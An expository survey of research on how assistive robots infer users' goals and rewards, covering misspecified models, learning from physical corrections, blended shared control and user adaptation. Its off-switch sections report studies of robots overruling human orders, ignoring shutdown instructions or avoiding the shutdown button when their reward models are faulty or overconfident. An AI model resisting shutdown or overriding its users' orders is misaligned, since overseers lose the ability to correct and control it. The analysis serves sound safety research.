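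In one example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a person with a high θ prefers high numbers. The robot sees the action 0.9 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 have a habit of choosing numbers within a tiny interval around 0.9, which makes those numbers a billion times more likely. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they act on this habit only about 0.1% of the time, and the divergence between their behaviour and the robot's model of it is only about 0.02. Yet a θ near zero explains the observation far better. Such a person is unlikely to exist, because the habit has to match the robot's data exactly.

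The positive result rules out such sudden changes:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence

The average covers the situations the person actually encounters. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which applies to both the person and the model. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward by at least a certain amount as the reward parameters change. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple navigation problem can violate this assumption. They also assume that the data fit only one reward, which sets aside the goal ambiguity discussed in the earlier sections.

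A linear bound can still be very loose. For a person with false beliefs about how the world responds, they prove that

divergence ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward ÷ (1 − γ)² × error in the beliefs

where γ is the weight of a reward that comes one step later. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the factor in front of the error is 1,000. An error of only 0.01 in the believed probabilities then allows a divergence of 10, at which the bound promises little unless c is large.

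The experiments were more encouraging than these numbers. In three grid worlds and three versions of Lunar Lander, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the controls or were still learning the game. The error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the divergence. They then recorded ten real players, trained a program to imitate them, and gradually shifted the robot's model from a near-optimal player to this imitation. The inferred reward became steadily more accurate. This test was favourable because the imitation also served as the true human, so each step mixed in more of the correct model. A designer who improves a model by guesswork cannot be sure that each change brings it closer to the user's real behaviour.

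These findings are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues. A noisily rational model can be very far from a short-sighted person's actual behaviour, and the linear bound then allows a large error.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

It might seem that the robot could learn a person's biases and goals together from enough data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it cannot. They describe behaviour as the product of two hidden parts:

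behaviour = planner(reward)

The planner is the process, including any biases, by which a person turns a reward into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward can produce them with a suitable planner. Someone who steers to a cup may want it and pursue it efficiently. They may also want to avoid it but always choose the worst action for doing so, or want nothing and steer there automatically. If these explanations predict the same actions in every situation, observing more behaviour cannot distinguish them.

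The usual remedy is to choose the simplest explanation (Occam's razor), but that explanation is likely to be wrong here, because the true one has to describe a person's preferences and biases separately. An account in which people always want exactly what they do is simple because it needs no biases. The perverse user is also about as simple to describe as the efficient one, since reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description.

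Practical methods therefore use information from outside the observed behaviour. Reddy and colleagues learn the user's beliefs on tasks whose goals they already know. In a simulated grid world, a method that learned beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than theirs, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis to explain this. A single task with a known goal is not enough, because a belief that every button leads straight to the target would explain anything the user did on it. They therefore use several tasks, or assume that the user's beliefs are not too far from reality.

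Researchers have also tried to learn general biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and others concluded in 2019 that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

For a robot arm with three objects in front of it, the designer need only make the modest assumption that people generally move toward what they want, and no candidate goal is "avoid the cup". The argument matters more when a robot infers broad preferences from someone's choices, as in the supermarket, where a bias can look the same as a taste for flashy packaging.

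### Fitting the model to each user

When goals are known, a designer can also fit β to data instead of guessing it. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, fitted a single value, 0.045, to pilot data and used it for all 12 participants, who were new to robot arms. To allow for users changing goals, their model moves 10% of each goal's probability to the other goals before each update. With two goals, a probability of 100% therefore drops to 90%, and a single movement nine times as likely under the other goal makes the two equally probable.

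They compared this with the detour method from the first section, which assumes that the goal stays fixed. When participants changed goals partway, the old evidence became misleading, and the detour method often gave the wrong goal a high probability. The new method, which forgets some of that evidence, made significantly better predictions (p < 0.01). Forgetting didn't help when participants kept the same goal. In those cases the detour method identified the goal correctly slightly more often, though the difference wasn't significant.

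A larger study, *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* (Jain, 2019), fitted β separately for each of 30 people, six of whom had motor impairments. Half used a joystick and half a sip-and-puff device. Each person first did a training task with known goals, and Jain chose the β that best predicted those goals. On later tasks, a person's own β gave significantly better predictions than values fitted to other people (p < 0.001). The fitted values were higher for joystick users, whose input followed the goal more closely.

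This shows that β differs between people, but not how much a personal value improves on a good shared one. Jain compared each person's β with other individuals' values, some of which may have been extreme, rather than with one value fitted to the whole group. The study also did not test whether using a personal β improved the assistance. The version with a personal β shortened completion times, but it was compared with a version that ignored the user's steering and used only the distance to each goal.

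For participants with motor impairments, some inference methods had more trouble with joystick input than with sip-and-puff input. Jain suggests that limited hand movement or tremor made the joystick signal noisier. Only three such participants used each device, so the finding is tentative, but it is a reason to avoid taking β from users without impairments.

No value of β can represent a systematic habit. For the user who moves 30 cm straight ahead on the way to the cup, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces the probability the straight-path model gives the block from 84% to 47%. The cup still gets only 26%, because the model still treats the forward movement as a detour. A fitted value can also become outdated once assistance begins. Jain's participants did the training task without assistance, but Aronson and Short (2024) found that people deliberately change how they steer when a robot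 assists them.

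## When the inferred reward leaves out what the user cares about

An assistant can know exactly which cup the user wants and still carry it badly. People also care about how a robot does a task: whether the coffee stays upright, how high the arm lifts it over the table, how close it comes to a laptop. Robots commonly represent such preferences as a weighted sum of features:

cost of a path = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + ...

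Each feature is a number that the robot computes at every time step and adds up over the path, such as the hand's distance from the table. The designer chooses the features, and the robot infers their weights from the user's behaviour. The weights can take infinitely many values, compared with only three options in a list of three objects, but none of those values can express the wish to keep the cup upright if no feature measures its tilt.

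### A push the robot cannot explain

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied robots that learn from physical corrections. The user pushes the arm while it is moving, and the robot works out what path the push implies. The usual rule then changes each weight to favour that path:

new weight = old weight − step size × (feature on the corrected path − feature on the planned path)

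Suppose the robot learns a weight for only one feature, the distance to the table, and the weight starts at 0. The robot is holding a mug at an angle, and the user twists the robot's wrist to bring the mug upright. The twist also lowers the hand a little, so the summed distance falls by 0.4. With a step size of 0.5, the weight rises to 0.2, and the robot plans a lower path with the mug still tilted. The user twists again, and this time the hand rises and the summed distance grows by 0.6. The weight drops to −0.1, and the robot now plans a path that stays high.

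*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* shows this case on a real robot arm. The rule found the right weight when the user wanted the hand closer to the table, but when the user wanted the mug upright, it produced a series of meaningless weights for the table, and the arm's path oscillated. In an example from the 2018 paper, a person pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, so it learns to move closer to the table instead.

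A robot that considers many possible weights can go wrong in the same way as one whose list lacks the true goal. Suppose it considers two weights equally likely: 1, meaning that the user wants the hand low, and 0, meaning that height does not matter. With β = 1, a correction that lowers the summed distance by 0.4 is about e^0.4, or 1.5, times as likely if the weight is 1 as if it is 0. If straightening the mug also lowers the summed distance by 0.4 each time, five corrections multiply the odds by e^2, or 7.4, and the robot becomes 88% sure that the user cares about height. A robot that is cautious when uncertain will therefore become less cautious with more corrections.

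Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot check whether any known feature explains the push. They use β to measure the fit, as Zurek and colleagues later did for lists of goals, but here a push fits poorly if it wastes effort. The robot compares the actual push with the smallest one that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Suppose the user pushes with 5 units of force sideways and 1 unit down. A push of 1 unit straight down would have lowered the robot's hand just as much. Effort is the square of the force, so the user's effort was 26 when 1 would have been enough. This suggests that the user was not trying to lower the hand.

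To decide how low β has to be, the researchers recorded corrections whose purpose they knew. The robot uses these recordings to estimate the probability that one of its features explains a new push, and it scales the step size by roughly that probability. If the probability is 10%, the first twist of the mug would raise the weight on the table feature by 0.02 instead of 0.2. The robot still doesn't learn to keep the mug upright, but it learns much less that is false.

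### Tests with demonstrations and corrections

The 2020 paper first tested the idea on full demonstrations. Twelve people guided a seven-jointed robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot always considered the same three features: the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop. It compared 19 combinations of weights at nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

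When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the right weights a high β. The other two came too close to the laptop, and when the robot combined all twelve, the most likely β was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. When people had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot spread its belief almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β, which was meant to signal that no hypothesis fitted.

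Two further cases were less successful. The researchers repeated the request to avoid the body from a different starting position, where some people's routes also happened to stay away from the laptop. The robot became confident that these people wanted to protect the laptop. Other people's routes ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations correctly got a low β. When all twelve demonstrations were combined, the robot's confidence stayed low, so the diversity helped here.

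In the last case, people had to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot did have a feature for. The best path under that feature drops straight to the table and then moves along it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore fitted the correct weights poorly, although all twelve together were enough to identify them. As with lists of goals, a low β does not prove that a hypothesis is missing.

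For corrections, twelve other people each pushed the arm once per run to change its height, its distance from them or the cup's angle. The researchers then varied which features the robot's model included and recalculated β. β was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the included features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false from them.

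The main user study had 12 participants, 10 of whom had a technical background. The robot arm carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle. For each mistake, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. Participants saw the faulty path and the desired one, practised once and then corrected the robot in two recorded rounds with each learning method. Regret was the difference in features between the desired path and the robot's actual path.

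| | Robot knew the feature | Feature was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, compared with learning from every push | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower (p = 0.001) |
| Total change in the weights during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Smaller (p = 0.0025) |

In the survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of whether the robot completed the task correctly and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. This fits the method's design, which aims to keep the robot from learning the wrong things but does not add the missing feature.

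The test conditions were favourable because the robot had already learned what unexplained pushes look like from other people correcting the same arm, with the same features. Bobu and colleagues say the method depends on this calibration, which they cannot yet automate. A robot in someone's home would encounter wishes that nobody had recorded beforehand.

### More features can hide the missing one

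Giving the robot more features, the obvious remedy, also makes it easier for the robot to explain an input wrongly, because it has a richer set of hypotheses to choose from. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem. With enough features, some combination of weights will fit almost anything a user does once.

With enough features, the formula for pushes gives an infinite β whatever the user meant. A push on a seven-jointed arm consists of seven numbers, one for each joint. Requiring a push to have the same effect on one known feature rules out many alternatives, and each further independent feature rules out more. With seven such features, only the actual push is left, so it is also the smallest push with that effect. The wasted effort is then zero, which makes β infinite. The studies avoided this by estimating β separately for each feature, but each added feature still makes it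 more likely that an unrelated push will point in the direction of one of them.

More data helps only if it varies. A hundred demonstrations from a position where the route away from the user's body also avoids the laptop would increase the robot's confidence in the wrong explanation. Adding a demonstration from a position where avoiding the body and avoiding the laptop require different routes could expose the mistake.

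Later work tries to make the user's input less ambiguous or to add the missing feature. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method that updates only the feature a correction changed most. This reduces unintended learning among known features, but if the cup's tilt isn't one of them, the robot will still update another feature. Feature Expansive Reward Learning has the user teach a new feature by moving the arm from where the feature is strong to where it is weak, for instance from above a laptop to well away from it. The 2026 paper extends this by having the user move objects. The robot's motion stays the same while the user moves the laptop, so only the laptop can explain the change.

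Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features whose importance is unclear from the demonstrations. If people care about a feature, its value should be similar in all their demonstrations. If it varies widely, the robot says it is unsure about that feature and asks for demonstrations that address it. In a simulation and a user study with a real arm, this method recovered the reward significantly better than random requests or passive data collection. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of signal to choose which preferences to ask about. However, a robot can measure how much a feature varies only if it can already compute that feature, so this check would not reveal that the tilt is missing from the robot's features.

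### Why uncertainty can make an assistant defer

When Bobu and colleagues' robot cannot explain a push, it learns little from it and returns to roughly its original path. This is better than learning something false about the table, but if the user was trying to stop the arm, the robot resumes the motion they wanted to prevent.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot has a reason to let a person stop it. The robot can take an action whose value to the human is U, but it has only a belief about U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the human's decision gives the robot useful information.

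An example by Stuart Russell, which Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells, has an assistant called Rob that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees with a probability of 60%, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the values range from −10 to 90 instead, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5. In general, if the human is rational, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

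the smaller of P(U > 0) × average gain when U > 0, and P(U < 0) × average loss when U < 0

These are 18 and 8 for the first hotel, and 40.5 and 0.5 for the second. The advantage is never negative, but it shrinks as the robot becomes more confident.

When asking is only slightly better than not asking, a small chance of misunderstanding can make it worse. Neth points out that Rob might mishear Alice. If he confuses yes and no with probability e, asking about the second hotel is worth 40.5 − 41e, which is less than 40 once e exceeds 1.2%. For the first hotel, asking remains better until e reaches 31%. Neth adds that an assistant may also fail to value the answer, for example if its decision rule gives extra weight to the worst case and so leads it to avoid information that might mislead it.

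Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar calculation for a noisily rational human. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²,

advantage of waiting = σ² × average slope of the human's response − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its value rises. It is close to zero for someone who presses the switch at random. Waiting for that person then has no benefit to offset its downside, so a confident robot does better to ignore the switch. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

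A robot that ignores good evidence about what people want proposes worse actions, so the designer cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) later proved that, with a human whose rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

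The robot's uncertainty must also include the possibility that its action is bad for the user. Suppose the arm is carrying the tilted mug and the user reaches for the switch. The robot's reward model includes only the table feature, and under every weight it considers, finishing the job is worth between 2 and 5. Because it gives no probability to a negative value of U, the second number in the formula is zero and waiting has no advantage. If there is any chance that the user will press the switch by mistake, the robot expects to do better by preventing the press. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of such model errors to future work.

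### When a learner overrules an order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the effects of missing features. In its model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take an action. The robot uses the orders to infer how much weight the human gives each feature, then either obeys or does what its estimate favours. If the human sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model is correct, the robot can do better by sometimes disobeying than by always obeying.

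The simulations used ten actions and, in the standard case, ten features. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than one with the correct set, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. A robot that lacked features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than if it had always obeyed.

For example, suppose the arm can carry the mug 10, 20 or 30 cm above the table, and the user orders the 20 cm path because only that one keeps the mug upright. If the robot's reward model includes only distance from the table, the robot favours 10 cm when it infers that the user wants the hand low and 30 cm when it infers that the user wants it high. No weight on distance makes 20 cm the single best choice, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and overrules it.

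Milli and colleagues use this to test whether the robot is missing a feature. Their robot estimates the weights as those that best fit its orders. After a single order, this estimate leads it to obey as long as some weights make the ordered action the best. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and checks whether an estimate from each order alone would have led it to obey. If the answer is often no, the robot is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, the robot with this test did better than the original learner when features were missing and just as well when they were not.

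Both robots avoid learning from input that fits their models poorly, but Milli and colleagues' robot does what the user says, whereas Bobu and colleagues' robot gives the input less influence on its plan. Obedience is safer if the user is usually right about the immediate action, as with an order to stop, while keeping the old plan is safer if the inputs are often accidental, as when someone bumps into the arm.

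The researchers recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few, because extra features make it more willing to obey. But extra features also make it harder to notice that one is missing, which supports Bobu and colleagues' warning about rich hypothesis spaces. With ten randomly generated actions and a single feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values can be best. An order that depends on a missing feature will usually be one of the other eight and fail the test. With nine or more features, each of the ten actions is best for some weights, so every order passes, even if the user cares only about something the robot cannot represent. After the tenth order, the robot will start to act on its own estimate, with no sign that anything is wrong.

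### Ignoring a shutdown instruction

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) applies the same concern to the off switch. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the assistance game from the first section. In the paper's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programming mistake has flipped a sign, so that the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The robot assigns no probability to its formula being wrong.

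With the wrong sign, the risky action appears to be worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes it whatever the human orders. The robot may still learn θ from the orders, but neither value would change its choice. In 5% of cases, the robot has the wrong formula and θ is 1. These cases contribute −2.5 to the human's average result, and the other 95% contribute at most 1.9, so the human loses on average.

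Adding a shutdown instruction does not help if the robot decides for itself whether to follow it. Shutting down is worth 0, which is less than 2 or 54. Carey then compares several ways of making the robot comply:

| Design | Behaviour of the faulty robot | Human's best average result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to shut down | Ignores the instruction | Below 0 |
| Shutdown is hard-coded | Shuts down | 0.9 |
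| Shutdown is hard-coded, but the robot can avoid the situation in which it applies | Avoids it | Below 0 |
| The robot also gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | 0 |
| The reward for shutdown equals what the robot expects from continuing, and avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | Above 0 |
| The same reward, but avoiding the button gains a little | Avoids it | Below 0 |

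The 0.9 comes from a strategy in which the human first orders the safe action. A working robot carries it out for a reward of 1. A faulty robot starts on the risky action instead, and the human shuts it down for a reward of 0. The last two rows show that even a tiny gain from avoiding the button is enough to defeat the compensating reward.

Carey also found a gap in Milli and colleagues' test. Suppose the robot's software treats two different actions as one, and the robot always performs the worse of the two. During the trial period, the human keeps ordering what the robot registers as the same action, so the robot predicts every order. It passes the test and then repeats the wrong action indefinitely. If the better action was to shut down, the robot will never shut down.

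He concludes that shutdown should depend only on a small module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the reward, the starting belief or the list of actions is wrong. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and he leaves open how to achieve that. A switch that cuts power to a robot arm's motors comes close to such a module. The low α that Fu and colleagues use gives a weaker guarantee of the same kind, because the user can overpower the robot whatever goal it has inferred.

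These examples prove only that the failure is possible. The 10% error rate is an assumption, and Carey's robot cannot account for the possibility that its formula is wrong. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over obedience that depends on the robot's own estimate, citing Milli and colleagues for the view that it is desirable and Carey for the view that it is a flaw.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic about catastrophic cases. He argues that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and that an agent that learns from it will often want to comply. We would expect resistance only if we assumed that the agent was badly confused about what people want or largely indifferent to it. Carey's faulty robot is confused in this way. His example doesn't show that real systems are likely to have such errors,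 but where they do, Thorstad's argument gives no reason to expect compliance, because the system interprets the request using the same faulty model.

A correct model does not guarantee deference either. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four conditions, an assistant of this kind shuts down when it should. The conditions include that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the assistant knows what the human has observed. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the human and the assistant know different things. The assistant has code for deleting files and knows which version of the operating system it suits, but not which version is running. The human knows which version is running, but not which one the code suits.

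| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. Even though the human is perfectly rational and the assistant has the right reward, their best joint strategy has the assistant act without asking half the time.

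Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In these cases the human benefits from the assistant acting on its own. But a person deciding whether to switch the assistant off sees only that it went ahead without asking, as a faulty one would.

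## How much help to give, and how help distorts the evidence

An assistant pulls too hard or too weakly more often than it needs to be stopped altogether, because it has to set α, its share of control, while it is still unsure of the goal. Farhadi and colleagues attribute the core challenge of shared autonomy to this tension between inferring the goal and choosing how much to help. The level of help also affects the inference, because people steer differently when a robot helps them, and the robot has to infer the goal from that altered steering.

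### A bet on the inferred goal

Choosing a high α is a bet that the inferred goal is right. Suppose strong help saves s seconds compared with weak help when the robot has the right goal, and loses l seconds when it has the wrong one. If the robot is wrong with probability e, strong help is faster on average when

e < s ÷ (s + l)

If strong help saves 5 seconds when the robot guesses right and loses 15 when it guesses wrong, for example, the robot can be wrong up to 25% of the time before the help loses more time than it saves. By the same formula, a belief threshold of 80% suits a task in which a wrong guess loses four times as much as a right guess saves.

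Dragan and Srinivasa tested this bet in a 2012 study in which eight students controlled a robot's arm by moving their own. The student always had to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. Each student did this eight times, once for each combination of an easy or hard task, a right or wrong prediction, and timid or aggressive help. In the hard tasks, the object was at the limit of the interface's reach.

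Both kinds of help depended on a simple measure of confidence:

confidence = max(0, 1 − distance to the predicted object ÷ D)

where D is the distance beyond which the robot does not help. With D = 50 cm, the confidence is 0.6 at 20 cm from the predicted object, whether or not the user wants that object. Timid help increased with confidence but levelled off before the robot had full control. Aggressive help took over as soon as the confidence passed a threshold.

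To make the robot's predictions correct, the researchers told it which object the student had to grasp. To make them wrong, they had the robot predict the closest object, so its prediction was wrong until the student's input came nearer to the correct object.

| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Both about equally fast, opinions split | Timid faster and preferred |
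| Hard task | Aggressive faster for every student, and preferred | Timid faster and preferred |

A task took about 28 seconds on average. Wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds, and hard tasks added 22.9. Aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower than timid help overall. That figure is misleading on its own because the robot was wrong in half the tasks. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that aggressive help would be more efficient if the robot were wrong in less than 16% of cases.

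These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much time each guess saved or lost. If the difference between the two modes depends linearly on the error rate, a difference of 19.4 seconds at 50% and zero at 16% implies that aggressive help saved about 9 seconds when the robot was right and lost about 48 when it was wrong, so one wrong guess cancelled the benefit of about five right ones.

The 16% limit on wrong predictions is specific to this mix of tasks. On the easy ones, aggressive help saved almost no time even when the prediction was right, so it would have been worthwhile only if predictions were almost never wrong. On the hard ones, the acceptable error rate was probably higher. Two differences from normal use suggest that the limit for a real assistant is lower than 16%. In the study, a right prediction was right from the first moment, whereas a real assistant has to wait for evidence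 and so saves less time. A wrong prediction also corrected itself once the student got close enough to the right object. If the robot had kept to its wrong goal, the loss would have been greater.

Frequent errors may also have changed how the students behaved. In a shorter report on the same study, *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa add that students stopped trusting the aggressive mode after seeing the robot make a mistake, and could not tell from its motion whether it was right. People might rely more on a robot that is seldom wrong, but also be slower to notice its mistakes.

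The students mostly preferred whichever kind of help was faster. But on easy tasks where the robot's prediction was right, some preferred timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's motion under aggressive help without realizing that they were no longer steering.

Dragan and Srinivasa use the effect of difficulty to explain why two studies from 2011 reached opposite conclusions. In one, people preferred to click on a goal and let the robot do the rest, and the task was a complicated motion-planning problem on which autonomy was much faster. In the other, people preferred manual control, and the two modes took similar amounts of time.

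### Two safe paths and one obstacle

In the bet above, a wrong guess wastes only time. But blending can cause a collision even when the robot has the right goal, as in the earlier example of a user and a robot steering around opposite sides of a vase. Trautman (2015) made this objection to blending as a general method in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*.

Suppose the vase is 20 cm wide and stands between the hand and the cup. The user steers to pass 15 cm to the left of its centre, and the robot plans to pass 15 cm to the right, which is slightly shorter. Counting distances to the right as positive, the blended path passes the centre of the vase at

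−15 + 30α cm

The hand hits the vase if this value lies between −10 and 10, which happens for every α from 0.17 to 0.83. With a lower α, the user gets almost no help, and with a higher one, the robot overrides a safe choice. Trautman asks what rule could pick the right weight here.

He proposes that the robot keep several safe paths in mind and choose the one that best combines its own preferences with the user's. In simplified form,

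score of a path = robot's preference for it × e^(−(distance from the user's path)² ÷ (2γ))

where a larger γ lets the robot depart further from what the user is doing. Suppose the robot gives the right-hand path a preference of 0.6 and the left-hand path 0.4, and γ is 225 cm². The left-hand path matches the user's, so it keeps its score of 0.4. The right-hand path is 30 cm away, which reduces its score to 0.6 × e^(−2) = 0.08. The robot therefore helps the user pass on the left, although it would have gone right on its own.

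Ordinary blending turns out to be a special case of this method. If the user is heading one way and the robot's preferences form a single normal distribution around one path, the path with the best score is exactly a weighted average, with

α = γ ÷ (γ + variance of the robot's preferences)

A robot with a precise plan gets more control than one that could accept many small variations. Trautman proves that when either the user or the robot has more than one distinct option, averaging their commands is generally no longer the best compromise between safety, efficiency and agreement with the user.

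This result is about Trautman's model, which defines what counts as the best compromise. He ran no experiments, so the result does not show how often blended commands cause collisions. His method also needs good estimates of what the user might do, so the errors described in the earlier sections could make it go wrong too.

A simpler solution is to block any command that would cause a collision. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes a thought experiment in which this fails. A robot is in a hallway full of people waiting for an elevator, and its operator wants to take it to a service elevator behind them. The operator hears that the elevator is coming, knows that the crowd is about to move and steers straight ahead. The robot detects only that people are in the way, so the safeguard overrides the operator and sends the robot toward the wall,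 where it gets caught at the edge of the moving crowd. The safeguard is more reliable for an arm next to a vase, because the vase stays where it is, but it does not help the hand get past.

*Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) keeps blending but varies α. The system uses reinforcement learning to give the person more control at decision points, where the robot has several reasonable options, such as two ways around an obstacle or two candidate goals. In the example, α would fall in front of the vase and could rise again once the user had chosen a side. The user would then be without help only while choosing.

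Researchers are still working on this problem. *Robot Trajectron V2* describes the main challenge in planning for shared control as coordinating with a user who may take any of several routes. It also notes that others have applied Trautman's framework to wheelchair navigation.

### How an assistant confirms its own guess

Trautman's second objection is that systems that infer a goal and then blend count the user's input twice. The input affects the robot's plan through the inferred goal, and then enters the average directly. A designer could compensate by changing α, but he sees no principled way to calculate by how much.

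Counting the robot's own motion as evidence is a more serious error. With hindsight optimization, the hand in the table example drifts toward the block when the user lets go of the joystick. If the assistant infers the goal from the hand's path, it will give the block a probability of 84% after 30 cm, just as it did when the user steered that way. That is above the 80% threshold, even though the user has done nothing, and every further centimetre toward the block raises the probability.

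Javdani and colleagues avoid this by updating the belief only on the user's input, so it does not change while the joystick is released. This breaks the part of the loop within the robot's own calculations, but another part runs through the user, who responds to the robot's movements. When Dragan and Srinivasa's students followed the robot without noticing, their input agreed with the robot's guess because the robot had led them towards it.

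### How people steer when they get help

In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) studied these responses directly. In their first experiment, 24 people played a computer game, using the arrow keys to move a spiked ball and pop drifting bubbles. The ball was hard to control because it could cross the window in less than a second. Each person played for one minute with direct control, one minute with α = 0.5, and one minute with α = 1, where the keys affected only the computer's belief about which bubble the player wanted.

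More help led to more popped bubbles. The players also described different strategies for each level of help. The table shows how many of the 24 players mentioned each of five strategies, and some mentioned several:

| Strategy | Direct control | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active control | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Following the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
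| Random input | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Minimal input | 0 | 2 | 8 |

With α = 0.5, one player "stopped caring about accuracy since the system took care of it". Many aimed at a cluster of bubbles and let the computer do the rest. Recorded key presses support these accounts, because players changed direction significantly less with each increase in help.

This is a sensible way to use an assistant, but it removes the information the assistant needs to choose between nearby goals. In the table example, a user who leaves the final choice to the robot and starts by aiming halfway between the cup and the block gives no evidence for one over the other, whatever the value of β.

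Dragan and Srinivasa found the same problem with a robot arm. Their inference methods identified the right object for significantly more of the movement when help was timid (p < 0.01), which they attribute to less precise input under aggressive help. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020) measured how much effort users put into steering at four levels of α:

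| α | Average effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 |
| 0.25 | 85.5 |
| 0.5 | 65.1 |
| 0.99 | 43.6 |

The reduction was significant at 0.5 and 0.99. Reducing the user's effort is one of the main purposes of assistance, but the user's input is also the assistant's evidence about the goal. If a user steers only half the time, with the same precision, the assistant takes twice as long to become 80% confident of the goal.

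Help in the wrong direction changes people's steering in another way. In Aronson and Short's second experiment, passers-by used a robot arm to pick up one of two cups filled with candy. The "assistance" had no information about the cups and pulled toward three arbitrary points around them. With α = 0.5, the 30 participants picked up a cup in 35% of their first four attempts. The 16 who had succeeded at most once then tried again with α = 0.2 and the arm moving at half speed, and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. The lower speed and the practice probably contributed to the improvement along with the lower α.

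Participants had to work out how to counteract the pull. Some found positions where the arm stayed put without further input. Others first moved the joystick around to see how the robot responded. An assistant that infers goals could easily mistake these movements for an attempt to reach something.

When a user counteracts the robot's pull, their input can also point to the wrong goal. Suppose the user wants the block, which is straight ahead, while the robot pulls toward the cup at 10 cm per second with α = 0.5. The robot's command is 6 cm per second to the right and 8 forward. To move the hand straight ahead, the user has to steer 6 to the left and 8 forward, which is directly toward the canteen. An assistant that uses only the user's input and assumes that people steer toward what they want will take this as evidence that the user wants the canteen.

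The assistant therefore needs a model of how people steer when it is helping. Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa (2016), in *Learning User Models During Shared Autonomy*, point out that researchers usually learn such models from people working without help. They propose starting with one of these models and adjusting it as little as necessary to fit data from assisted use. The robot could then avoid actions it predicts the user would resist.

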